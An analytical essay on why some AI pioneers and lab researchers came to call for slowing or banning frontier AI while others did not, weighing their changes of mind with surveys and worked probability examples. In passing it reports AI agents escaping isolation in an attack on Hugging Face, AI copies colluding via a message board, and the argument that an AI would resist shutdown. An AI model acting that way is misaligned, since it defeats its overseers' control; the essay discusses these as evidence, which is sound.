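*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) gives the fullest case for staying. Amodei argues that the chance of disaster depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see what it is doing and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong, so he rejects the comparison to rolling dice with fixed odds. Since several companies can build powerful AI, he thinks a careful one among them lowers the risk for everyone.

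He says this works partly through hiring. When someone turns down other companies and joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks the recruit to tell those companies why. After a few such messages, he writes, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice, an effect he calls a "race to the top". OpenAI promised to admit independent evaluators soon after Anthropic did, which is the sort of result he means, though Altman had his own reasons by then.

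Anthropic used the same reasoning when it removed its pledge to pause in February 2026, arguing that if it paused alone, less cautious rivals would dominate the industry and the world would be less safe.

The change also shows the limits of the race to the top, because competition pushed Anthropic away from its own restraint before other companies were bound to follow. Amodei has since called for similar restraint by law, with rules that block the training or release of a model that reaches certain abilities without matching improvements in safety, and speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. A law that bound every company would answer Anthropic's objection to pausing alone.

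Coxon's argument for leaving is that everyone can use the same reasoning to justify staying. If each company believes the others are reckless, each can conclude that it must win, and the race continues with every competitor thinking itself the responsible one. He called this an arrogant gamble for a private company to take, and said that trying to solve alignment during a race should require extraordinary confidence that no better course exists. He urged researchers at the laboratories to demand different conditions rather than put their heads down and say that it will happen anyway.

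In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, a 2 December reply to Amodei, thezvi objects to the race to the top. Amodei admits that this strategy works best for the leading company, and that leading speeds up the field. So Anthropic pulls its rivals toward superintelligence as well as better practices. That may be a fair exchange if those practices are good enough to control a superintelligence. thezvi thinks they are "woefully inadequate", and Hubinger's admission that there is no plan yet supports him. thezvi also suspects that some recruits praise a practice because it helps them get the job, which would give other companies a false idea of how much it matters.

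Coxon's argument doesn't remove the drawbacks of leaving. Anthropic can replace a pretraining researcher, probably with someone less worried, and a resignation gets public attention only once. Hubinger stayed and still said openly that the company has no plan, though far fewer people would have heard him if Coxon hadn't resigned first.

Amodei also says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Since February the company has had no pledge specifying when it must stop, so the decision depends on the judgement of people who already believe AI can be built safely.

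## Why these builders changed position and their colleagues did not

Coxon and Hubinger worked for the same company and feared much the same thing, but only Coxon left. Hinton, Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, but LeCun thinks the other two are wrong about the risk of extinction. The evidence alone can't explain why some builders called for a stop, because their colleagues had most of it too.

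### Four builders, four questions

A builder who starts calling for a stop may have changed their mind about how dangerous AI is, how soon the danger will come, or what anyone can do about it. Or they may only have started saying in public what they already thought.

| | More worried than before? | Expects it sooner? | New view of what people can do? | Only public statements changed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
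| Leahy | No. In 2021 he was already explaining why a robot might stop its owner from switching it off | Somewhat. EleutherAI thought in 2021 that there was time; in 2022 he planned for AGI in five years | Yes. In 2021 he thought nothing could stop development; he now campaigns for a ban | No. He was writing about the danger in 2019 |
| Hinton | Yes. In 2018 he told people to worry about nuclear war and viruses instead | Yes. From "no sooner than 2070" in 2015 to a couple of years in 2026 | A little. He signed the call for a prohibition but doubts that governments will adopt one | No. Interviews from 2015 and 2018 record his older view |
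| Bengio | Yes. He had read the argument by 2019 but didn't take it seriously | Yes. From decades or centuries to 5–20 years in 2023 | Yes. He now designs AI without goals and proposes treaties | Probably not, though he is the main witness to his earlier view |
| Coxon | Unclear. He chose Anthropic for its caution, so he was worried before he resigned | Unclear. His warnings about 2027 date from after he resigned | Yes. He stopped believing that a careful company was enough | Partly. He says many colleagues share his fear in private |

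Coxon is the hardest to classify. Formosa Deportiva's *OpenAI rules out IPO this year* (2026), a reprint of a CNBC report, quotes his charge that OpenAI and Anthropic were "gambling with our lives". That charge and his account of what his colleagues feared both date from September 2026, and neither shows what he thought when he joined OpenAI three years earlier.

### What moved them

Surprise at what the models could do explains Bengio's change of position best. According to VentureBeat's *AI pioneers Hinton, Ng, LeCun, Bengio amp up x-risk debate*, he wrote in a Canadian newspaper in October 2023 that his "apprehension steadily grew" as chatbots improved over the year. Surprise also explains a good part of Hinton's change, since he had expected reasoning to come late. It explains little of Leahy's, because he was already impressed by GPT-2 in 2019 and responded by copying it. Coxon spent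 three years helping to produce the improvements, so they can hardly have surprised him as much as they surprised outsiders.

LeCun saw the same chatbots as Hinton but did not change his position. In 2022 both men told VentureBeat that critics were wrong to say neural networks had "hit a wall". A year later they disagreed publicly about the risk of human extinction from AI.

How much a surprise should change someone's mind depends on what else could have produced it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that Bengio and LeCun each start by giving a 10% chance to the idea that scaling soon leads to human-level AI. If Bengio thinks a fluent chatbot is five times as likely if the idea is right as if it is wrong, his 10% becomes about 36%. If LeCun thinks language is the easy part and somebody would have built a fluent chatbot either way, he stays at 10%. Both have calculated correctly, but they disagree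 about what fluent language is evidence of, and seeing more of it won't resolve that disagreement.

Arguments alone seem to have persuaded hardly anyone to change position. Hinton already doubted in 2015 that people could control a machine smarter than themselves, and Bengio read Stuart Russell's book in 2019, but both kept working on AI. Hinton's argument that copies of an AI can pool what they learn helped persuade Bengio, but only after ChatGPT had shaken him, and Hinton himself had worked out most of that argument by 2018. Leahy had known the standard arguments for years, and Coxon says that people at Anthropic understood the risk well.

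A builder might also turn to governments because their own plan for safety had failed. This fits Leahy's move from Conjecture to ControlAI in 2026, but he signed the pause letter three years before Conjecture closed. He had lost faith in interpretability by the month of that letter, though, so a smaller failure may have come first. Coxon's plan to work for the more careful company lasted four months. The explanation doesn't fit Hinton, who had no such plan, or Bengio, who started his after he had changed his mind.

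Leahy changed his mind most about coordination, giving up his belief that nobody could hold the technology back. Coxon made a smaller change of the same kind when he decided that the attack on Hugging Face had made agreements between American laboratories more feasible. Hinton doesn't fit this pattern, because he supports a ban that he doesn't expect to get.

The remaining explanation, that people see the danger or admit to it once they no longer depend on an AI company, does not fit every case. Hinton left Google so that he could speak freely. But Bengio works at a university and had no AI company to leave when he changed his mind, and Leahy signed the pause letter while running a company that sold AI software.

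Many people also voice alarm about AI while still working for the companies that build it. In September 2026, The Straits Times' *OpenAI top scientist urges ‘extreme caution’ with pace of AI* reported Pachocki's warning alongside OpenAI's plan to build an automated AI researcher in less than two years. Sam Altman has postponed OpenAI's stock market listing, calling it "ill-advised" for now because of safety concerns. *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reported that on 30 November he asked for limits on how smart superintelligence can get relative to people, which governments or companies could raise as safety measures improve. In a company blog post that day, he called it "imperative to continue building smarter AI".

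Working for an AI lab doesn't stop people from admitting the danger, but it may affect what they ask for. Pachocki and Altman want slowdowns and limits that let OpenAI keep going, while Hinton and Leahy want a prohibition. There are exceptions, since Cerón Uribe at OpenAI and Scholz at Google DeepMind both backed the Sanders bill. People who want a ban are also presumably more likely to resign, which could explain some of the difference.

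### LeCun: wrong machine, wrong motive

LeCun has hardly changed his position since 2023. In June of that year, he called the idea of an existential threat "preposterously ridiculous" (Taylor, 2023, *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity*). That October, when he was chief AI scientist at Meta, he conceded that some technology leaders were genuinely worried, but he thought they were wrong to assume that superhuman AI was close and would resemble the language models of the time.

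LeCun now runs his own company, AMI Labs. On 16 September 2026, four days after Amodei called for pacing, he told an audience in Paris that language models are not a viable path to human-like intelligence, according to Alliancy's *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine* (2026). His alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). A language model learns by predicting the next word. A JEPA system turns what it observes into a compact internal description and learns to predict the description of what comes next. If it saw a video of a glass sliding off a table, it would have to predict that the glass will hit the floor, but not where every splinter will land. LeCun thinks a system needs this sort of model of the physical world before it can plan sensibly.

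If LeCun is right about language models, the companies are spending their money on an approach that won't work, and a law that caps the computation for training them would target the wrong technology. But LeCun also wants to build human-like intelligence, using a different approach. His objection to language models is therefore a reason to expect danger later, and he needs a separate argument that there will be none.

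According to *Yann LeCun, ex-directeur scientifique de l'IA chez Meta, dit n'avoir aucune crainte*, LeCun thinks the urge to dominate is a product of human evolution and doesn't follow from intelligence. He expects AI systems to pursue specific objectives inside guardrails that their designers build in. The point about evolution is probably true, but Hinton's argument doesn't depend on an urge to dominate. A robot sent to fetch coffee would stop its owner from switching it off, even with no interest in power, because it can't fetch the coffee if it is off. LeCun's point about guardrails is stronger, and his main disagreement with Bengio is over whether they would hold. Bengio expects a capable system to find loopholes in any rule written in ordinary language.

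They also interpret the attack on Hugging Face differently. LeCun argues in El Destape's *Está delirando* that OpenAI ran its agents in a badly isolated environment and that the agents did what their designers built them to do. Better isolation might well have prevented the attack, but OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents and got it wrong, which isn't reassuring if safety depends on engineers getting it right every time.

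According to Capacity's *Don't listen to CEOs*, LeCun told Axios in 2026 that AI tools are "still not very good at reasoning". That claim has become harder to maintain. By December, according to Landymore, an AI-written solution to the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous unsolved problems in mathematics, had thrown mathematicians into disarray. If the proof holds up, the system that produced it can reason, although LeCun could still say that it knows very little about everyday objects such as glasses and tables.

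LeCun also suspects the motives of the people sounding the alarm. He told Axios that chief executives "have a vested interest in propping up the power of the products they sell", and he fears that large companies will shape the rules to keep out newcomers. Some companies might, but commercial interest can't explain the warnings of Hinton, who left Google, or Coxon, who gave up his Anthropic shares. LeCun is now a chief executive himself and promotes the alternative to his rivals' products.

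### Sutskever and Gao: the same worry, inside a laboratory

Ilya Sutskever was one of the students who built the 2012 image-recognition program with Hinton. He later co-founded OpenAI and, with Jan Leike, led its research on controlling superhuman AI. In 2024 he left and founded Safe Superintelligence, a company that aims to build superintelligence, which Hinton wants governments to prohibit.

He takes the danger seriously. He signed the extinction statement in 2023 and *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the laboratory employees' request for tools to slow development. In a comment on *Pacing the Frontier* that appears to be his, he writes that the power of future AI will require unprecedented measures, and that pacing works only if countries do it together and well, because "a bad implementation can make things worse".

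Sutskever's answers to the four questions would resemble Hinton's on the danger but differ on what people can do about it. He founded a company to build safe superintelligence, which makes sense only if somebody can build it safely and it matters who does. His history is also evidence against the idea that builders change position because their plans failed. His work on control at OpenAI ended after he and its other leader left, and he responded by starting another laboratory.

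Leo Gao led the work on EleutherAI's dataset and then went to work on alignment at OpenAI, the company whose models EleutherAI had been copying. Leahy wanted to do alignment research outside the large laboratories, and Gao does it inside one. Both choices follow from thinking that alignment is the problem. Choosing between them depends on whether a company will use the results to make its models safer or just stronger, and by 2023 Leahy had decided that it would just make them stronger. Gao, like Hubinger, could reasonably think that his leaving would hurt safety work more than it would slow the race.

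### Biderman and the case for staying open

Stella Biderman, who became EleutherAI's executive director, never accepted the danger as a reason for secrecy. *EleutherAI on AI, Innovation, and the Open Source Ecosystem*, her statement to a US Senate forum in late 2023, says that the founders started the group because withholding models like GPT-3 stifled innovation and research into those models' abilities, limits and biases. The group's 2021 retrospective had called alignment the core of its motivation. Both accounts may be accurate, since volunteers join a project for different reasons. A volunteer who came for the research had less reason than Leahy to change course when the models grew.

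Biderman calls AI safety "a real and pressing issue" but thinks keeping models closed only hides their dangers. Companies add filters that users easily get around, and they suspend researchers who test the limits of their products. With an EleutherAI model, anyone can search the training data to check whether the model copied a passage from it. As an example of the harm secrecy does, she cites Minerva, a language model for mathematics that Google built in 2022. Mathematicians got almost no use out of it because Google wouldn't release it to them. When she told a workshop that EleutherAI was reproducing it, a dozen academics came up to thank her.

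Her argument is strong for models like these, but weaker where she says that questions of reliability and control are "very easy to answer" when models are open. Having the parameters makes it possible to investigate these questions, but nobody has found them easy to answer. And if closed models' filters fail, an open model's filters fail at least as badly, because a user can retrain the model to remove them.

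Biderman and Leahy even draw opposite conclusions from the fact that many countries can build this technology. Biderman points out that only the smallest of the five largest language models then public came from the United States, and concludes that the American government should pay for more computing power for open research. Leahy concludes that a ban has to be international.

### Belrose's case against a pause

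Nora Belrose, a researcher at EleutherAI, went further and argued that stopping would itself be dangerous. *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (Belrose, 2023) argues that nobody gets a complicated system right the first time, so engineers have to test it, fix what goes wrong and test again. During a pause, alignment researchers could test their ideas only on GPT-4 or weaker models, which she thought developers could already align pretty well. She offered the years before GPT-3 as a warning, because researchers then had nothing like a general AI to study. In her view, they produced a lot of philosophy and some misleading ideas that took hold because no experiment could refute them.

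She was also far more hopeful than Hinton about training. Parents can't see or adjust the connections in a child's brain, and most children still turn out reasonably decent. Developers can read and change every parameter of a neural network, so she calls networks "white boxes". She expected training to remove any secret plan a model had to kill its users, because the planning wouldn't help the model score well and training favours the simplest arrangement of parameters that scores well.

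Belrose also argued that a pause could lead to a sudden jump in AI capabilities if governments stopped large training runs while manufacturers kept improving their processors. She assumed that the computing power a given sum buys doubles every two and a half years, which makes it 16 times as great after ten years and 256 times after twenty. When the pause ended, a company could use this hardware overhang, as it is called, to build a model far beyond the last one, without any intermediate models to learn from. She thought almost all the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI came from sudden jumps like that.

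She expected a real pause to cover only some countries, and careless developers to move to the others. A worldwide pause also worried her, because she thought enforcing it would very likely take a global government that might become a permanent tyranny. In the discussion under the essay, she put that risk at 30% to 40% if the pause worked, and the risk from failed alignment at 1% to 2%.

By her numbers, a worldwide halt is a mistake because it would bring at least a 30% chance of tyranny to avoid a 2% chance of extinction. It would still be a mistake if the chance of extinction were 10% to 20%, as Hinton estimates. Anyone who accepts her figure for tyranny has to oppose a halt unless they think extinction is very likely. The argument therefore depends less on the danger of AI than on the figure for tyranny, which she gave no calculation for.

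One critic replied that she was imagining a world body with military powers, when a treaty with inspections might be enough. Treaties have mostly contained nuclear weapons without anything like a world government. Scher and colleagues later drafted a treaty closer to what the critic described, though they admit that it would open some paths to authoritarian rule.

The same critic complained that nobody was proposing to pause for a while in a few countries and then lift every limit at once. Advocates wanted rules that would allow a dangerous kind of model only after its makers had shown it was safe. Belrose answered that advocates wouldn't get enough countries to sign, so their campaign would produce a partial pause. Another reader would accept a modest jump from the overhang in exchange for more time overall. Tracking and capping chips, as Scher and colleagues propose, would also keep much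 of the overhang from building up.

Readers of *AI pause will likely backfire* questioned its white-box argument. They pointed out that a model may behave well in training either because it has acquired good aims or because it has learned to behave well in that setting, and that nobody had tools to tell which. Training also rewards planning and gathering information, which are useful to a system with bad aims too. Belrose replied that a model has internalised a goal if it keeps pursuing it in new situations, which makes this an ordinary question about how networks generalise. Researchers can study that, and she thought they already knew a fair amount about it.

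Belrose put the question fairly, but the evidence since then has mostly gone against her. According to Pachocki, the agents in the Hugging Face attack followed one rule and ignored others, so good behaviour in training hadn't fully carried over. One of Belrose's defenders had been reassured by the idea of running an AI as a billion separate copies, because no copy would know whether the others were checking its work. But in July 2026, hundreds of copies found a message board and cooperated.

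Her point about learning from experiments has held up better, and Amodei gives nearly the same reason for opposing a pause in 2023. But that reason applied to stopping at GPT-4, and he now uses it to argue for slowing down.

### What surveys and long arguments show

*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) lists estimates of 0% for LeCun, about 50% for Hinton and Christiano, and almost 100% for Yudkowsky. Lists like this make the disagreement look absurd, but they are rough. Hinton's usual public figure, for example, is 10% to 20%.

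*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey of 111 people who work on AI, most of them academics. Their answers fell into two clusters. Some respondents saw future AI as a tool that people can control and switch off, and others saw it as an agent that would develop its own drives. Overall, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% thought that people generally overstate those risks.

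Many didn't know the arguments. Field found that 63% of respondents had never heard of "instrumental convergence", the technical term for the reasoning behind the coffee-fetching robot, or knew only the name. Field also asked about "scalable oversight", which means supervising systems more capable than their supervisors. Among respondents who knew that subject well, 15% thought we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the rest.

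Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity, but it could equally be that worried people read more about safety. The links are also weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and disagreeing that people overstate the risks was 0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation. Only about a tenth of the people he emailed replied, and most of the safety researchers among them came from the fellowship programme that supported his study.

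He also ran a small experiment in which participants answered the same questions before and after reading one of four short texts. Three were warnings about technology and the fourth was an ordinary news article about AI. Opinions shifted slightly towards concern, but too little to rule out chance. Participants rated a passage by Stuart Russell most convincing. The small shift isn't surprising, since Bengio had read a whole book by Russell without changing course. Unfamiliarity with the arguments can't explain LeCun's position either, because he has debated them in public with Hinton and Bengio for years.

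Perhaps people need longer than five minutes to change position. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes how 22 people spent eight weeks in April and May 2023 trying to work out why they disagreed about AI. Eleven were sceptics, nine of them "superforecasters", people with outstanding records at predicting events. The other eleven were specialists who were worried about AI. Both groups read background material, argued online and on video calls, and looked for questions whose answers would change their minds.

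| Median answer | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Chance of AI better than people in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Year when AI replaces people as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
| Chance of severe harm from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

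The concerned group's estimate was 250 times the sceptics' at the start and about 167 times at the end. Many participants said even this change didn't come from the arguments. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31, and each group could summarise the other's case well, so a lack of effort doesn't explain the remaining disagreement.

Both groups agreed that very capable AI was coming and that it might eventually do great harm. They disagreed about how long it would then take to build AI far more capable than people, how often AI systems would develop goals that lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone and how well society would respond. These disagreements reflected different starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group thought of the large mammals that died out on most continents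 after humans arrived.

The study was small, and the organisers chose people because they disagreed strongly, so it is better evidence about entrenched opponents than about an undecided engineer. But an earlier, longer exercise had the same result. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that specialists and superforecasters argued for four months, with incentives to share their best arguments, and neither side materially changed the other's views. Beliefs change a little more often when scientists run joint experiments with their rivals. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of participants reported that somebody had changed their beliefs, 24% reported no change and 41% said it was complicated.

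Readers of the institute's summary argued about what the stalemate meant. One thought that anyone predicting something unprecedented has to argue at length, while a sceptic can just point to history. Another agreed, but said that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that one that doesn't persuade people with good forecasting records is probably not good enough.

The sceptics gave little weight to theory but said they would respond to real demonstrations of dangerous abilities, such as an evaluator finding that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown. The Hugging Face attack comes much closer to that than anything available in 2023, so their estimates from spring 2023 may be out of date. Hinton and Bengio behaved rather like these sceptics, since both had known an argument for years and acted on it only when AI systems seemed to confirm it.

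The heads of the companies went through something similar in 2026. Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes* attributes their new support for slowing down partly to incidents involving existing models, whereas earlier debates had been about hypothetical ones. In July Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a standards body that would test frontier models before release and might eventually coordinate a slowdown. When Amodei published his essay in September, Altman and Musk endorsed it on social media almost at once, and Hassabis called it the "right path forward".

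Peer influence may also explain the speed of the change. In the 2023 study, one of the most informative questions for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds about AI risk. By September, the heads of the laboratories had all seen the same incidents and each other's posts.

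## How much weight a builder's change of mind should carry

Most people can't check for themselves whether AI is likely to get out of control. They can see that Hinton told people in 2018 to worry about other things and has since changed his mind, and they have to decide how much that should change their own views.

Builders deserve a hearing partly because they know how training works and often see results before the public does. Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic* reports that Coxon got early access to OpenAI's first reasoning model in late 2023 and tried it on a tricky crossword. The public had to wait until 2024 for a model of that kind. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reports that he asked other researchers whether they wanted to start training a superintelligent system "without a rigorous understanding of its mind", a question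 about work in his own field.

But builders specialise. Will DePue, a former colleague, told the paper that Coxon was "building the brain" and that somebody else then taught it how to behave. Coxon is therefore a good witness on how quickly models are getting more capable, but a weaker one on whether later training can make them safe. Hubinger's agreement with him carries more weight on the second question, because working on it is Hubinger's job.

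A warning also counts for more if the speaker gives something up to make it, because few people make sacrifices to say what they don't believe. But the sacrifice only shows that the speaker is sincere, and a sincere speaker may still know little about the subject. Jensen Huang made this distinction when he said that he admired Coxon's courage but questioned his claims about the future.

### What the speakers gave up

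Of Coxon, Hinton and Leahy, Coxon made the clearest financial sacrifice. Axios pointed out that other researchers who resigned over safety, particularly from Google, did so after years of work, when they presumably owned their shares. Coxon left Anthropic with no shares, and said he no longer had anything to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation".

Coxon kept his OpenAI shares. He hasn't disclosed how many he has or what they are worth, according to NDTV's *I Like Money, Bro*, but investors valued the company at $1.25 trillion in November 2026. At Stanford that month, the political scientist Robert Reich asked whether keeping the shares undermined Coxon's credibility. Coxon said he would donate the proceeds if he thought it would change anything, and a few days later he promised to donate them.

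Reich had a fair point about Coxon's integrity, since someone who accuses a company of gambling with everybody's lives should be uncomfortable about profiting from it. But Coxon's shares are probably a reason to believe him, because he was calling for limits that could make them worth less.

He also became famous, and Hindustan Times calls him a face of AI safety. He probably didn't resign for fame, since he had barely any online footprint and says the reaction surprised him, but fame could influence what he says from now on. He may also be able to return to the career he gave up. He told the Stanford audience that he wasn't sure he had been right to leave, because he might have had more impact by staying and doing safety research, and that going back was "not completely out of the question".

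Hinton left Google at 75, about a decade after it bought his company, so the salary probably mattered little to him. The risk to his reputation was greater, because a scientist who says his field may kill everyone invites people to ask why he spent fifty years on it. He gained a far larger audience, but he already had a Turing Award and needed the attention less than most people would.

Leahy made the smallest measurable sacrifice. He joined ControlAI as Conjecture was winding down, and warning about the danger of AI is now his job. In 2023 he signed a call for a pause that would not have affected his own company. His consistency is better evidence of his sincerity, because he was already writing about the danger in 2019, when doing so brought hardly any money or fame.

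A researcher who turns against the frontier laboratories can now expect much more support than in the past, including an audience, allies and perhaps a salary. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that by October 2026 political committees favouring AI safety had become major funders in the American midterm elections. As warnings come to require less sacrifice, readers can infer less from each new one about the person giving it.

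Some of the money for safety work also depends on the companies' success. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports that Redwood Research, a nonprofit that investigated the Hugging Face attack, runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. The next $40 billion a year in funding depends on two stock market listings. A safety group in that position has a financial reason to want AI companies to do well, and therefore not to campaign for shutting them down.

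### Are the warnings advertisements?

A company that says its product could end the world is also saying the product is extraordinarily powerful. LeCun suspects chief executives of doing this on purpose, and Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day Amodei announced a delay for safety reasons.

Coxon wrote that his warning was "not a marketing stunt". At Stanford he said that AI companies pay lip service to slowing down so that their employees don't leave en masse. If he is right, executives' calls for a slowdown are weak evidence that the companies will slow down, but good evidence that many of their employees are worried.

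The industry hasn't behaved as if it thought fear was good for business. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped fund Leading the Future, a political committee that started with more than $100 million and set out to discourage AI regulation. According to The National, Altman said in September 2026 that the industry had done "a terrible job" of explaining AI's benefits, and he blamed some of the public's unease on that. Executives could still want to awe customers while reassuring legislators, so this doesn't rule out that they use fear as marketing. It does suggest looking at what a speaker asks for, since calling a product dangerous might help sell it, but asking governments to ban the next version probably wouldn't.

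Some AI enthusiasts make a different accusation, that Coxon's exit is part of a coordinated plot to bring in global regulations that favour the biggest companies. Licensing rules can do that, since a large company can afford the paperwork. But Coxon wants Anthropic to refuse to build AI that builds AI, and that demand would most restrict the few companies close to doing it.

Suspicion of advertising is a good reason to discount a chief executive who warns about AI while raising money, but a poor reason to discount Hinton.

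### How several changes of mind add up

Suppose a reader accepts that the builders are sincere and wants to know how much three changes of position should affect the reader's own view. The numbers in this example are invented.

The reader starts out thinking there is a 5% chance that the danger is grave. A pioneer changes position with probability 0.3 if the danger is grave and 0.1 if it isn't. The second figure is above zero because sincere experts sometimes become alarmed without good reason.

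The calculation is easiest in odds, where a 5% chance is 1 to 19. A builder is three times as likely to change position if the danger is grave as if it isn't (0.3 / 0.1), so each change multiplies the first number by 3. A refusal to change has probability 0.7 if the danger is grave and 0.9 if it isn't, so each refusal multiplies the first number by 7/9.

| What three pioneers do | Calculation | Odds | Chance that the danger is grave |
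|---|---|---|---|
| All change, independently | 3 × 3 × 3 | 27 to 19 | 27/46, about 59% |
| One changes and the other two echo the first | 3 | 3 to 19 | 3/22, about 14% |
| Two change independently and one refuses | 3 × 3 × 7/9 | 7 to 19 | 7/26, about 27% |

Independence accounts for the whole gap between 59% and 14%. Pioneers are independent if, whether the danger is real or not, one person's change of mind doesn't make another's more likely. If two of them would have followed the first in either case, their changes add no information.

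The ratio of 3 matters just as much, and nobody has measured it. If pioneers were equally likely to change position whether or not the danger was real, the reader's estimate should stay at 5% no matter how many of them did.

The third row looks like the case of the three Turing Award winners, two of whom changed position while LeCun refused. But Hinton and Bengio weren't fully independent, because Hinton's argument that copies of an AI can pool what they learn helped persuade Bengio. If Bengio only followed Hinton, the reader ends at about 11% instead of 27%. ChatGPT had already shaken Bengio by then, so the fair answer on these numbers is somewhere between the two.

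Hinton and Bengio could also have made the same mistake without speaking to each other, because both reacted to the same chatbots. If fluent language makes a machine look more intelligent than it is, it could have misled them both.

### Friends, teammates and Coxon's past

Coxon's case has more connections of this kind. He says he decided to leave on his own and then asked friends and people in AI safety for advice. One of them was Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI safety researcher whose own departure Coxon had noticed. According to NDTV's *Meet Jacob Coxon, Ex-Anthropic Researcher Who Sparked A Debate On AI Safety*, Kokotajlo assured him he was making the right decision. Joe Benton, Coxon's teammate at the International Mathematical Olympiad, left Anthropic's safety team for METR in late August, days before Coxon resigned.

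Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who has worked toward AGI for decades, thinks the press got the story backwards. *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (Goertzel, 2026) argues that Coxon was already a committed "doomer" when he joined the industry and timed his exit for effect, with help from the effective altruism movement. Effective altruists try to do as much good as possible with their money and time, and many of them worry about AI. Goertzel points to Coxon's 2021 fellowship at Newspeak House, a London college for people who want to change politics, and to a 2022 scholarship of $20,159 from the foundation behind Open Philanthropy. His source for the scholarship is another organisation's reading of the foundation's filings, and he admits that the exact figure is "online gossip at this point".

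Hindustan Times supports part of this. Coxon read Bostrom's *Superintelligence* at school, years before he built anything, and after he resigned, people in the AI safety community quickly amplified what he said. But his behaviour at the laboratories doesn't fit well with the theory that he joined them to change them. He took a job in pretraining and stayed in it when a friend argued that the work could be dangerous for the world. DePue remembers him as a "normal researcher".

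Coxon says he used to assume that governments would coordinate to slow development if that became necessary. His resignation is therefore evidence about how the companies and governments are behaving, and only weak evidence that the technology is more dangerous than outsiders think. If someone who already feared AI would resign with probability 0.5 when the danger is grave and 0.4 when it isn't, the resignation multiplies the odds of grave danger by 1.25, which raises a reader's estimate from 5% to about 6%.

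A builder's agreement can count as evidence even when another builder influenced it. Bengio knows enough about neural networks to find a mistake in Hinton's argument, so his agreement is some check on it. Someone who agreed only because Hinton is famous would add nothing. People who don't worry about AI influence one another too, and colleagues at one company share financial incentives and social ties as well as evidence, so a thousand of them staying counts for much less than a thousand separate judgements.

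### The builders who don't make the news

Reporters cover a researcher who resigns with a warning, but they have no reason to cover one who keeps working because the warning didn't convince them. The reader in the example heard about three pioneers who changed their position and needs to know how many pioneers there were in all.

If there were ten builders and the other seven refused, the three changes and seven refusals together multiply the odds by about 4.6, which raises the reader's probability to about 20%. If there were twenty, the seventeen refusals outweigh the three changes and the reader ends at about 2%, below the starting point, even though the headlines would be the same in both cases.

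The effect can even distort what the public hears from one person. Bengio explained his growing optimism about alignment in a long interview with a careers organisation in the spring of 2026, but he appeared on CBS News when he grew more alarmed in the autumn.

Surveys are useful because they include people who never make the news. In the December 2023 survey that Bengio cites, the median AI researcher gave a 5% chance of extinction-level harm, which is far from reassuring. The survey is a better guide than resignations to what builders in general think, although worried researchers may be more willing to answer.

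### Warnings that start companies

A warning might be correct and still make matters worse. Landau-Taylor (2025) argues in *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* that activists who fear AI have only accelerated it in the past and are on track to do so again.

A good deal of evidence supports him. If the account of Shane Legg's early career is right, DeepMind owes part of its start to Yudkowsky. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic with an emphasis on safety, and it is now one of the companies that frighten Coxon. Sutskever signed the extinction statement and then founded a company to build superintelligence. Goertzel adds that 80,000 Hours spent years advising ambitious young people to join OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic and change them from within, which also supplied those companies with talented staff.

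Some of the laboratory leaders who now agree with the campaigners first learned to worry about AI from them, so their agreement is not independent evidence of the danger. This does not affect whether the danger is real.

The older warnings also left ambitious listeners with an obvious course of action, which was to build advanced AI carefully before somebody careless did. A warning that nobody should build it is harder to turn into a business plan. But Musk signed a call for a pause and started an AI company in the same year, so a clearer message may not be enough. Silence would not have been safe either, because companies could have discovered that scaling worked without help from people who feared it, and they would then have had fewer staff who knew about the risks.

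### The danger and the ban

ControlAI's website opens by claiming that "top experts" rank AI's extinction risk alongside nuclear war, then claims that people can prevent this by prohibiting superintelligence. A visitor could easily miss that some of these experts support only the first claim. Hinton and Bengio support both, but Altman signed the extinction statement and continues to build AI.

Miotti did something similar with Coxon, calling the outcry over his resignation a "prime opportunity" to start working toward an international prohibition. Coxon had asked for much less. A month later, he was still saying only that the frontier might need some kind of slowdown, according to News.at's *KI-Experte erneuert Warnung vor "Auslöschung der Menschheit"* (2026).

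Politicians also read more into builders' warnings than the builders said. In November 2026 Alexander Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, warned that people could lose control of superintelligence. He asked the industry to take a very different path, and said he strongly believed it could build technology that leaves people with more power over their lives. Common Dreams reports that Representative Ansari responded by asking how many more engineers and scientists would have to warn Congress, and called for a pause and a ban. Wang hadn't asked for a ban, though she may be right about it.

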